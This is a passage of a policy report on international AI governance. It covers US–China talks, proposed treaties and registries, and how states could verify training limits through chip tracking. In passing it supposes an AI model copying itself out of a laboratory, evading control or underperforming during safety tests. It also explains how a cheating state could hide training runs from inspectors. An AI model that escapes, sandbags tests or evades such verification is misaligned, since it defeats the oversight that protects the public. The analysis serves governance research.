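Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Accounts of the meeting differ on how much it achieved.

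| Who gave the account | What they said | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government and state media | Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control | Any specific limit on military AI |
| Trump, to NBC | The leaders agreed that guardrails would be good, at least on a minimal basis | What "minimal" meant |
| Trump, at the White House on 20 November | The two of them would make "joint guardrails" | Their content and timetable |
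| Bessent, to CNBC on 20 November | No major military operation should go ahead without a human involved | How either side would apply this |

The Chinese account is the most cautious. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump what the countries ought to do, which is weaker than a joint commitment. The White House had not yet released its own account when CNA compared the two sides' versions soon after the meeting.

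The talk of minimal guardrails comes from Trump, in remarks that HuffPost Greece credits to Reuters. When the interviewer asked what he meant, he replied that the leaders had not gone into definitions. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, also found no details of the joint guardrails he announced the next day. These reports suggest that Trump wants some common rules with China, or wants people to think he does, but they do not show that the two countries have any.

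Bessent's claim about military AI is more specific and would be more important if both governments confirmed it. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death") asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. A person who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute has little control over the decision, despite being involved in it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the arrangement.

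If the understanding is real, it goes further than the one Biden reached in 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It might also be useful without monitoring, because both armies have some reason to comply. Neither gains much by letting software start a war that its leaders don't want. The temptation to break it is stronger during a battle, when an army that waits for human approval may lose to a faster one.

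Analysts disagree about the prospects for the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of safety talks. She thinks Chinese officials can see the infighting in Washington and don't know whom to talk to. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

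### Restraint at home

Some of the most practical steps of late 2026 were national. On 3 December, Trump administration officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord in September and set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and put minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. They also agreed to announce a process for checking that their models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways.

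Such a check might have prevented the Medicare breach, so foreigners could benefit from it without having a say in it. The accord is still voluntary, and its dates are for creating controls, which may not work. But the companies had a timetable within ten weeks of signing, while the incident channel was not yet operating seven weeks after the two presidents agreed on it.

Delo reports that China's government has also considered limiting the release of the most advanced models, and that it sent officials from its internet regulator and its economic planning agency to Chinese AI laboratories to discuss possible limits. Limits on open-weight releases could benefit other countries more than any declaration has so far. The visits took place while China was in contact with Washington, but China has its own reasons to keep hacking tools away from criminals, and there is no sign that it promised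 anyone such limits.

### What exists and what is missing

The table applies the four tests to the main efforts.

| Effort | Are the US and China both in it? | Does it bind? | Does new information move? | Has conduct changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES | Only the US | No | Yes, about testing methods | Probably, among institutes |
| International AI Safety Report | China backed the 2026 edition, the US did not | No | Little, as most of it is already public | Not clearly |
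| Summits | Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi | No | Little | Probably, through the Seoul promises |
| UN panel and dialogue | Scientists from both, but the US opposed the panel's appointment | No | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| Paris Declaration | Neither | No | Promised | Too early to tell |
| US–China talks | Both | No | Between senior officials, but not yet through the channel | Not clearly |

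Governments have gained common methods for some tests, shared assessments of the evidence and regular contact between senior American and Chinese officials. They have not created an international duty to test a model, report an incident or stop at an agreed level of danger. There is also no public case of one government's warning to a rival preventing harm from AI, although a successful warning might well stay secret.

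None of the efforts in the table is binding, and the one that has produced the most joint technical work excludes China. States have so far agreed to measures that require little sacrifice, as we would expect from the externality argument. The Seoul promises are a partial exception because companies have to do the work of writing a safety plan and open themselves to criticism by publishing it, though they decided for themselves how much to give up.

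Three years is a short time in diplomacy, so slow progress doesn't prove failure. The US Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty 16 years after it was signed. But nuclear bombs posed much the same problem in the 1980s as in the 1970s, whereas open-weight models have been catching up with the best closed ones at hacking within months. A warning system that takes years to negotiate could therefore miss many generations of models.

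## Which international arrangements have been proposed, and how would they work?

Governments have so far avoided AI agreements that would require them to sacrifice much, but researchers and some national leaders have designed more demanding arrangements. The table lists four kinds from least to most demanding, starting with a promise to pass on warnings and ending with giving up the right to develop the most advanced AI at home.

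| | Shared warning and crisis response | Certification backed by trade | Limits on development | One international project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | Any willing governments, companies and AI safety institutes | Any state that enforces the standards | The United States, China and as many others as possible | States that agree to stop their own most advanced work |
| What triggers action? | An incident, or a danger described in advance | A state's failure to supervise its developers | A large training run or a worrying test result | An attempt to build advanced AI outside the project |
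| Who decides? | Each government for itself | An international body judges states, and its members restrict trade | AI safety institutes or a treaty body | The project's member states |
| What happens to a violator? | Bad publicity, and perhaps a lost deposit | It loses trade and perhaps chips | Its government has to stop it, and one draft allows force | Member states shut the work down |
| Which risk does it suit best? | Cyberattacks and outbreaks that have already begun | Misuse of commercial AI, and accidents with it | Loss of control | Loss of control, and a race between states |

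### Shared warning and crisis response

Sharing warnings is the smallest step, because each government would still decide what its own developers may build. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the world lacks even this. AI companies' safety plans explain when a company would stop its own work, but not what everyone else should do if its precautions fail. Suppose a model copies itself out of a laboratory but can't improve itself further. Cloud providers would have to decide whether to search their customers' machines for it, and power companies whether to disconnect from the internet, without knowing what the others would do.

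Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel writes a library of possible emergencies.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan. It says what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps. For instance, a hospital's plan might depend on an AI service that the cloud provider's plan would switch off.
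4. The participants rehearse, and the panel updates the library after each drill or real incident.

A company with a good plan might get lighter regulation or government contracts. It might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met. The bond would have to be large, because if stopping a model for a month cost $1 billion in sales, a company would rather lose a $100 million bond. But a large bond would give companies a reason to describe their conditions vaguely. Mengesha accepts that some might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that a full registry could make everyone feel safer than they are.

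The case for the registry rests partly on experiments in which players must together contribute enough money to avert a disaster. Contributions collapse when nobody knows how much is enough, which Mengesha attributes to each player's doubt that the others will pay. This supports the registry only partly, because filed plans would show what others intend but not how close the disaster is. The registry's main advantage is that it can start small. One country could run it alone, or two allies could use compatible procedures and let others join later.

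Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, commit to exchanging data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. Separate agreements would require a government notified of such harm to respond as far as its own laws allow, and would set a minimum response that every member could manage.

This proposal is based on the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late 2025, Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images of real people, including children, every hour. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain and France investigated, and xAI blocked the images only in countries where they were illegal. But the case is weak evidence that faster warnings would help, because regulators knew about the problem within days and lacked power over a foreign company.

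The breach of Australia's Medicare website is a better example. If OpenAI had told the American institute as soon as it had documented the breach, Australia would have learned of it by 14 August under a 48-hour rule, nearly four weeks before OpenAI's own warning. But OpenAI had no duty to tell the institute, so a network of institutes also needs countries to require companies to report such incidents.

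### Preparing an agreement for after a crisis

Chatham House thinks the United States and China won't accept binding limits under present conditions, and recommends preparing for when a disaster changes their minds. Diplomats would draft treaties now, settling the main duties, definitions and means of enforcement, but leave them unsigned. The drafts would come in separate parts, so that governments could use some after a biological attack and others after a financial crash. Similarly, negotiators drafted an amendment to the ozone treaty covering HFCs, a group of gases that warm the climate, years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016.

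Each government would also give its AI safety institute a formal role in emergencies. It would adopt emergency powers that take effect only under conditions set in advance, and courts would check for abuse. Rapid-response teams of experts would help diagnose incidents abroad. Chatham House proposes basing these teams in the network of AI safety institutes and starting with allies, whereas Just Security proposes including China from the beginning. Allies share secrets more readily, but a team without Chinese members would be little help if the dangerous model came from China.

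The Chernobyl disaster shows how quickly a crisis can produce an agreement. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours.

Covid-19 had no such result. Chatham House compares it with the financial crisis of 2008, when the harm hit the major powers alike, its causes were fairly clear, and capable institutions with authority already existed. An AI disaster might meet none of these conditions. If a cyberattack crippled only American hospitals and China denied involvement, the United States might retaliate instead of negotiating. An agreement reached only after a catastrophe would also come too late to prevent that catastrophe.

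### Certification backed by trade

Warnings alone don't give a careless state any reason to supervise its developers. Robert Trager and colleagues try to provide one in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organisation, which would judge whole countries rather than companies:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state turns them into law and licenses any company that trains models above a certain size. Cloud providers refuse to serve companies without a licence.
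3. The organisation checks whether the state enforces these laws, and certifies it if it does.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones, and can also refuse to sell them chips. A state that keeps trading with uncertified countries can lose its own certificate.

Civil aviation already works a little like this. An international body checks how well each state supervises its airlines, and other countries can restrict flights from states that do it badly. The inspectors don't need to know how each aircraft manufacturer runs its business. Similarly, the AI organisation could check whether a regulator does its job without seeing a company's most valuable secrets. But a government that wants a favoured domestic company to succeed may supervise it leniently and hide this from the inspectors.

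The strength of the threat depends on how much of the market the members control. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of AI products a year and would have to spend $2 billion of that to meet the standards. It gains by joining if certified states buy more than 20% of its exports. If they buy 60%, staying out would cost it $6 billion in exports, but if they buy only 10%, staying out would cost it $1 billion and save it $2 billion. So the first members have little leverage, and the scheme becomes more attractive as it grows.

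Trade is a sensible choice of incentive. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties failed to have their intended effects, but those on trade and finance did better. This could be partly because states sign trade agreements to do what they already want. An AI certificate, however, would require them to do things they might prefer not to.

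Certification would work best against careless companies that sell abroad, but customs officers can't easily tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design an imported car. A developer that gives its models away has few exports to lose, and a scheme for civilian AI doesn't cover armies.

### Conditional limits on development

Certification relies on each government to apply general standards. A stricter kind of agreement would let outsiders decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to continue. Scholefield and colleagues propose such an agreement, a conditional AI safety treaty that would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. They think it can't be effective without both the United States and China.

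The treaty would apply to any model trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. The AI safety institutes would set and revise this threshold. The highest threshold in earlier proposals is ten thousand times the lowest, as the table shows. For comparison, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴.

| Who proposed the threshold | Operations | Would it cover GPT-3? | Would it cover Kimi K2.5? |
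|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 10²¹ | Yes | Yes |
| Tolga Bilge | 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | No | No |

A low compute threshold would burden developers of models that nobody fears today, while a high one would miss one of the leading open-weight models of early 2026. Any threshold also goes out of date as better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Proposals for how often to review the threshold range from once a year to every couple of months.

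Above the threshold, institutes would test the model during training, with access to its inner workings. Private auditors would examine the developer's security and how it manages risk. If the institutes weren't convinced that the risk was acceptable, the developer's government would have to make sure that work on the model paused. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory from these rules, although several earlier proposals would.

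These arrangements depend heavily on who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues quote, wants tests that would plainly show policymakers that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil think the developer should have to show that it is safe, as in other high-risk industries. The treaty leans towards Miotti and Wasil's view.

Suppose 200 models cross the threshold over several years and 10 of them are dangerous. If institutes have to prove that a model is dangerous, they might catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly pause 10% of the safe ones, or 19 models. About 70% of all pauses would then be of safe models. If developers have to prove that a model is safe, the institutes might catch 9 but wrongly pause 40% of the safe models, or 76. Avoiding one more catastrophe could easily be worth 57 more needless pauses, but the companies and governments harmed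 by the pauses would complain long before anyone knew which ones had been needless.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to avoid such judgements by banning large training runs. It expects superintelligence to end in human extinction unless governments stop its development. Under its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² operations would have to be reported and monitored.

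Under the same draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A secret laboratory running 16 H100s at 40% of their maximum speed would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. The coalition would also stop research that could make training much more efficient, because it might let somebody build a dangerous model below the limit. People could keep using existing AI.

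MIRI's draft is much harder on violators than the conditional treaty, which doesn't set a penalty for a government that refuses to order a pause. Coalition members could start with sanctions and, if these failed, sabotage or destroy the hardware. An attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start a catastrophic war. That risk makes sense to somebody who believes that one successful project would kill everyone, but a government that puts the chance of losing control at 1% will probably consider the attack more dangerous than the project. The danger of war is smaller if the United States and China are both members and the violator is a weaker outsider. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

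### One international project

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its member states would let one highly secure laboratory, whose main purpose would be safety, continue developing advanced AI and would stop all other work on it. They would share the benefits fairly, and companies could still develop AI for narrow tasks.

Later versions mostly differ on when the monopoly begins and whether it has a limit. Miotti and Wasil would give MAGIC sole control above 10²⁴ operations. Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over at 10²³ and would itself have to stop at 2.5 × 10²⁵. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define the monopoly by level of risk instead of compute. An international laboratory would build models above a "tolerable" level, and nobody could build a model with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

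A single international project would have no competitors, so it could take as long as it needed, and researchers from rival countries would learn about dangers at the same time. But members would have to believe that no government was continuing its own work in secret, and there might be no outsiders able to find the project's mistakes.

A more basic objection is that the project would concentrate power. If it succeeded, the people in charge would have sole control of the most powerful technology in the world. They might use it to dominate everyone else, or the host country might send in soldiers to seize it. Voting rules can prevent ordinary abuses, but only while the losing side can still make the winners obey them. Bilge's upper limit would reduce this danger. So would a rule that the project must stop before its AI could overpower a state, provided someone could tell where that point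 was.

The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up before the controls began, and the two countries never agreed. American AI companies lead today, so Chinese officials would probably raise a similar question about who stops first.

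### One dangerous model under two designs

To see how the warning network and the conditional treaty differ, suppose Canada belongs to both. A Canadian company finds that a model it is training can take over a well-defended power grid, an ability that all members have agreed to treat as dangerous. The company reports the finding to Canada's AI safety institute.

| | Under the warning network | Under the conditional treaty |
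|---|---|---|
| Before Monday | The company has filed a plan for this case, but no outsider has necessarily tested the model | The institute has tested the model during training, because it passed the compute threshold |
| Monday | The Canadian institute learns of the danger | The Canadian institute learns of it and can examine the model itself |
| Wednesday | Foreign institutes know, if the 48-hour rule covers dangers as well as harm | Foreign institutes may know, but the treaty sets no deadline |
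| The next few weeks | Other governments warn their power companies and ask their own developers to run the same test | The institutes decide whether the risk is acceptable |
| Who can stop the work? | The company, or Canada if its law allows | Canada, which has to do so if the institutes reject the model |
| What if nobody stops it? | The company may lose its bond, and other countries can protest | Canada breaks the treaty, but faces no set penalty |

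The network spreads the news quickly but may never be activated, because Just Security's deadline applies when harm has crossed a border, and in this case nobody has been hurt yet. Members could fix that by adding a danger threshold as a second trigger. The warning should be brief, because sending ten governments the details of what the model can do and where it is would also help spies and thieves who want to steal it.

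The treaty provides a way to stop the work, but it could be slow. Foreign institutes may not have the security clearance to examine the model, so they would have to rely on Canada's findings. The proposal also has no voting rule to settle a disagreement, such as Canada's institute thinking the risk acceptable when Japan's did not. The two designs would work better together, with the network warning power companies in the first two days while the institutes decided about the model. An emergency power of the kind Chatham House recommends would let Canada order a pause in the meantime.

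If the company's training run had exceeded 10²⁴ operations, the company would have broken the law under MIRI's draft before it discovered anything. If the run was smaller, the discovery would show that the limit was too high.

### One central body or many linked ones?

All of these designs need someone to set standards, judge evidence or call governments together. In September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway suggested a new institution within the United Nations in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the institution could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when an AI system crossed a threshold. The call doesn't specify the threshold.

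Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. Stubb also prefers that model but left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) ("22 countries call for international oversight of AI under human control"). Støre and Stubb did not ask for a pause in development.

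*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a paper led from Beijing and Cambridge, also favours the UN because nearly every country belongs to it. It criticises rules made by "small cliques" and proposes a UN platform that could set standards, oversee countries' conduct and later add binding conventions. Experts would discuss ordinary risks there, and national leaders would deal with the gravest ones.

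Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the main considerations in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of other international bodies.

| Consideration | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | It has more authority over its members than a dozen small ones |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Poor countries can't afford to send experts to every forum |
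| Slowness and brittleness | Many bodies | One body adapts slowly, and if it fails there is no substitute |
| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Strict rules put states off, so a body that everyone joins tends to have weak ones |
| Forum shopping (choosing the body most likely to give the answer one wants) | It depends | States can use it to escape good rules or to get round a blocked institution |
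| Coordination of policies | It depends | A good central body can prevent conflicting rules, but separate ones sometimes organise themselves |

Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that the details matter more than the choice between one body and many. They also warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because states might be unable to replace it.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects AI to be governed by a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. Climate policy already has one, made up of treaties, scientific panels, development banks and groups of cities. The paper gives three reasons to welcome this arrangement for AI. First, studying AI, sharing its benefits and limiting its military use are different jobs that different institutions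 should do. Second, membership can vary by subject, open to all for some and limited to a few capable states for others. Third, governments can begin with informal promises instead of waiting for a treaty.

Carnegie also warns that, with no one in charge, the institutions may leave gaps or duplicate work, and that rivals can set up competing bodies to undermine those they dislike. It cites cyberspace as an example, where disagreement among the major powers has badly fragmented governance.

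In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) proposes that AI safety institutes grow into a network, as internet emergency teams did. In 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was disorganised. Governments, companies and universities then set up their own emergency teams, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST let them exchange information but had no authority over them. The AI safety institutes would have common methods, accreditation and supervised access to models. Such a network could find more faults, because a researcher in Nairobi might notice one that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

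The comparison with the internet works well for finding and repairing faults, because most network operators want to keep attackers out. It is less convincing when a developer knows its model is dangerous and wants to continue. Komaitis admits that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. Even a well-connected institute can't test a model if the developer won't give it access.

The usual objection to loose networks is that they can't restrain a determined outsider, and in a weakest-link problem one outsider may be enough to cause a catastrophe. But a central body may not be able to restrain one either. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, although the IAEA had inspected its sites and reported its violations. The IAEA has no army and refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.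 An AI agency built the same way could put pressure on a small state but couldn't act against the United States or China.

Opponents of a central body also fear that it would be slow, too powerful, or captured by the companies it oversees. Slowness is a real problem. For example, governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, but the treaty that greatly extended its duties dates from 1968. Capture is likely wherever companies hold most of the expertise. Companies would have only one agency to influence, but a small national institute may be easier to win over than a large international one.

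How dangerous an international AI agency would be depends on its powers. An agency that only publishes standards threatens nobody, but one that can enter any data centre and halt any training run could favour its host country, pass secrets to a government or block the rivals of a friendly company. An agency that builds the most advanced AI itself would be more dangerous still. States could reduce these risks by separating the inspectors from the people who order a halt, and by letting a court overturn those orders, but each safeguard would make the agency slower in an emergency.

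The case for a single international body is weak for warnings and tests, because separate institutes can work in parallel and check one another. It is stronger for a limit on development, because members need one threshold and one decision on whether work on a model may continue. Even then, the limit needs only a small body that makes a few decisions, and powerful states would enforce it.

### What could a coalition do without the United States or China?

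A coalition of middle powers already exists, though only as signatories to a call by Finland and Norway. The call began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) ("President Stubb and Norway's prime minister"). Komaitis reports that more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the Netherlands, but not the United States, China or Britain. Stubb hopes the United States and China will join, and Støre wants the G7 and G20 groups of large economies to take up the subject.

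The coalition's most usable leverage is access to its members' customers. A company could afford to leave Australia over its rules, but leaving thirty countries at once would be expensive. Together, the members could demand that developers report incidents affecting their territory, allow independent tests and warn them about dangerous models, including those used only inside the company. In the trade example above, members need to buy more than 20% of a country's AI exports before compliance pays. European customers alone might be enough to persuade some companies. Like the EU's rules, this pressure would have little effect on a Chinese developer with hardly any foreign revenue.

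Using this leverage could also hurt the coalition. If a leading developer defied the coalition and withdrew, members would lose models they need to find weaknesses in their own software. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs or stop selling them chips. A demand for incident reports is therefore more credible than a demand to stop training, because a company could easily comply and would look bad if it refused.

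The Netherlands could in principle apply stronger pressure by withholding its chip-printing machines from factories that serve reckless developers. But the machines contain American parts, so the US government also has a say in where they go. Existing data centres would keep running, so this pressure could slow the growth of computing power over several years but would not help against a dangerous model next month.

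Middle powers can also be useful without threatening anyone. Chatham House notes that they can offer neutral places to negotiate and hold deciding votes in international bodies. They could draft the treaties that Chatham House wants ready for a crisis, and rehearse their response together. If thirty countries improved their defences and warned each other quickly, they would protect many people from cyberattacks, even if neither the United States nor China took part.

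The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines shows what a coalition can achieve and what limits it. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But those members had their own mines to destroy, whereas middle powers have few frontier models to give up. Several of Russia's neighbours, including Finland, also left the treaty when they began to fear an invasion.

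A coalition without the United States or China could reduce misuse and limit the damage from accidents, but it couldn't stop an American or Chinese laboratory from losing control of its AI system. If one of the two countries joined, the coalition would gain authority over some of the most dangerous projects, and the other country would have to decide whether to trust the coalition.

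## Could states check that others keep an agreement?

A government has little reason to hold back its own AI companies if it can't tell whether a rival is doing the same. How easily it could check depends on what the two governments agreed to.

### Which promises are easy to check?

A developer can hand over test results to show that it kept a promise to test models before release, but inspectors also need to know that it tested the model it actually released, and that the model didn't perform below its actual ability during testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access to training. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but no Chinese rule gives an outside evaluator a long-term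 position inside a laboratory.

Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that US regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. But those inspectors work for the plants' own government, and an AI company would be much warier of an evaluator from a rival country.

A promise to report incidents is harder to check, because a country that hides its incidents looks the same as a country that has none. Victims don't always notice an incident, as the Medicare breach showed. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on insiders. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for secret AI projects, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But exposing a secret government project is riskier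 than reporting fraud at a bank.

To check a limit on training runs, inspectors also have to show that something did not happen. They have more evidence to look for, because a large run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and somewhere to put the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into checking that developers describe their declared work honestly, that nobody does undeclared work in known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat will choose whichever route is checked least well. If inspectors have a 99% chance of catching a forbidden run in a known data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, a determined cheat will use a hidden one and face a 20% risk of being caught.

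Rules about how people use a finished model are even harder to check. Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them without leaving a trace and may be able to run the copy on ordinary consumer hardware. Inspectors might be able to check a service with millions of customers, but not a single copy on a private server. Rules on weapons are the hardest to check, because no army wants a rival to examine its weapons' software. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states have a "very limited" ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons today, and that this ability would still be limited after five years of serious effort. Human control of military operations, which Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on, is a rule of this kind.

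A ban on AI research, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, may be the hardest to check. Scher, who works at MIRI, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. He lists 28 possible checks, from whistleblowers to lie detectors, and says that some are not ready to use. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea works at a large scale, so the later stages of a secret project would be easier to detect.

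### Checking a training run through its chips

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on chips, because governments can count them and few companies can make them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could use chips to reconstruct a training run:

1. Governments register every advanced AI chip when it leaves the factory and keep track of who owns it.
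2. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the AI model it is working on and computes a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint of the data. Anyone with the data can compute the same code, but nobody can work out the data from the code.
3. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
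5. The developer proves that the training it recorded would have produced the part of the model behind each hash. Inspectors can then tell how big the run was and whether it broke a rule.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip, because finding one chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. If the run uses 1% of all registered chips, a random sample of 230 has a 90% chance of including at least one. If it uses 0.1%, inspectors need a sample of about 2,300 for the same chance.

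Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could detect any run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within a month of its end. He assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the current number of chips at 20.2 million, so his estimate is still roughly right if most of them are about as fast as an H100.

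Shavit's design left several problems unsolved. Many older chips lack the security features it needs. Chips used for AI training can also run climate simulations, which inspectors can't easily tell apart from training without examining the computation itself. Repeating a training run doesn't give exactly the same result, so inspectors have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

Baker and colleagues add other sources of evidence, so that one check may catch cheating that another misses. They describe six layers: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. For example, a power meter could show that a supposedly idle data centre was running at full speed.

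If each of the six layers had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one exposed it. But the layers may not be independent, because a government that could frighten its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

### How a large run becomes a small one

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's law begins to apply, needs about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, and so completes roughly 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time.

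A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips is hard to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that it uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out in satellite images because the building is fairly small. They cite a test in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

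Every year, researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so developers need fewer chips for a given result. If efficiency triples every year, then two years later developers could match the 10²⁶-operation run with a ninth of the operations. They would need only about 3,200 chips for 100 days, even if the chips hadn't improved.

Estimates of this yearly gain vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold gain, while Bengio and colleagues give a range from twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of 179 models across 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Its estimates of the gain are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives Ho, Denain and colleagues' figure as about sixfold.

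| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations for the same result after two years | Chips needed for 100 days | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 7,200 | 18 months |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 12 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 7 months |

So a run that satellites could probably find today might become much harder to find within 7 to 18 months. However, a single rate may not apply to runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain over ten years could be only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Those runs are far too small to be a concern, but the difference is a reason to be careful about extending the trend to smaller runs.

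A fixed limit therefore becomes weaker every year. If efficiency triples annually, then in two years a developer who stays just below 10²⁶ operations could build a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ operations today. To keep the same models out of reach, the treaty's members would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would then have more companies to watch and smaller sites to find. With 20.2 million chips in the world, they would need to sample about 1,600 chips for a 90% chance of catching a run that used 29,000, but about 14,500 chips if the run used only 3,200.

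Shavit replies that the most worrying training runs may be those near the frontier, which will probably stay large. This is a good answer if the main danger comes from abilities that nobody has had time to prepare for. It is less reassuring if a model with a certain ability could escape human control whenever somebody builds it, because more and more people will be able to afford to build it.

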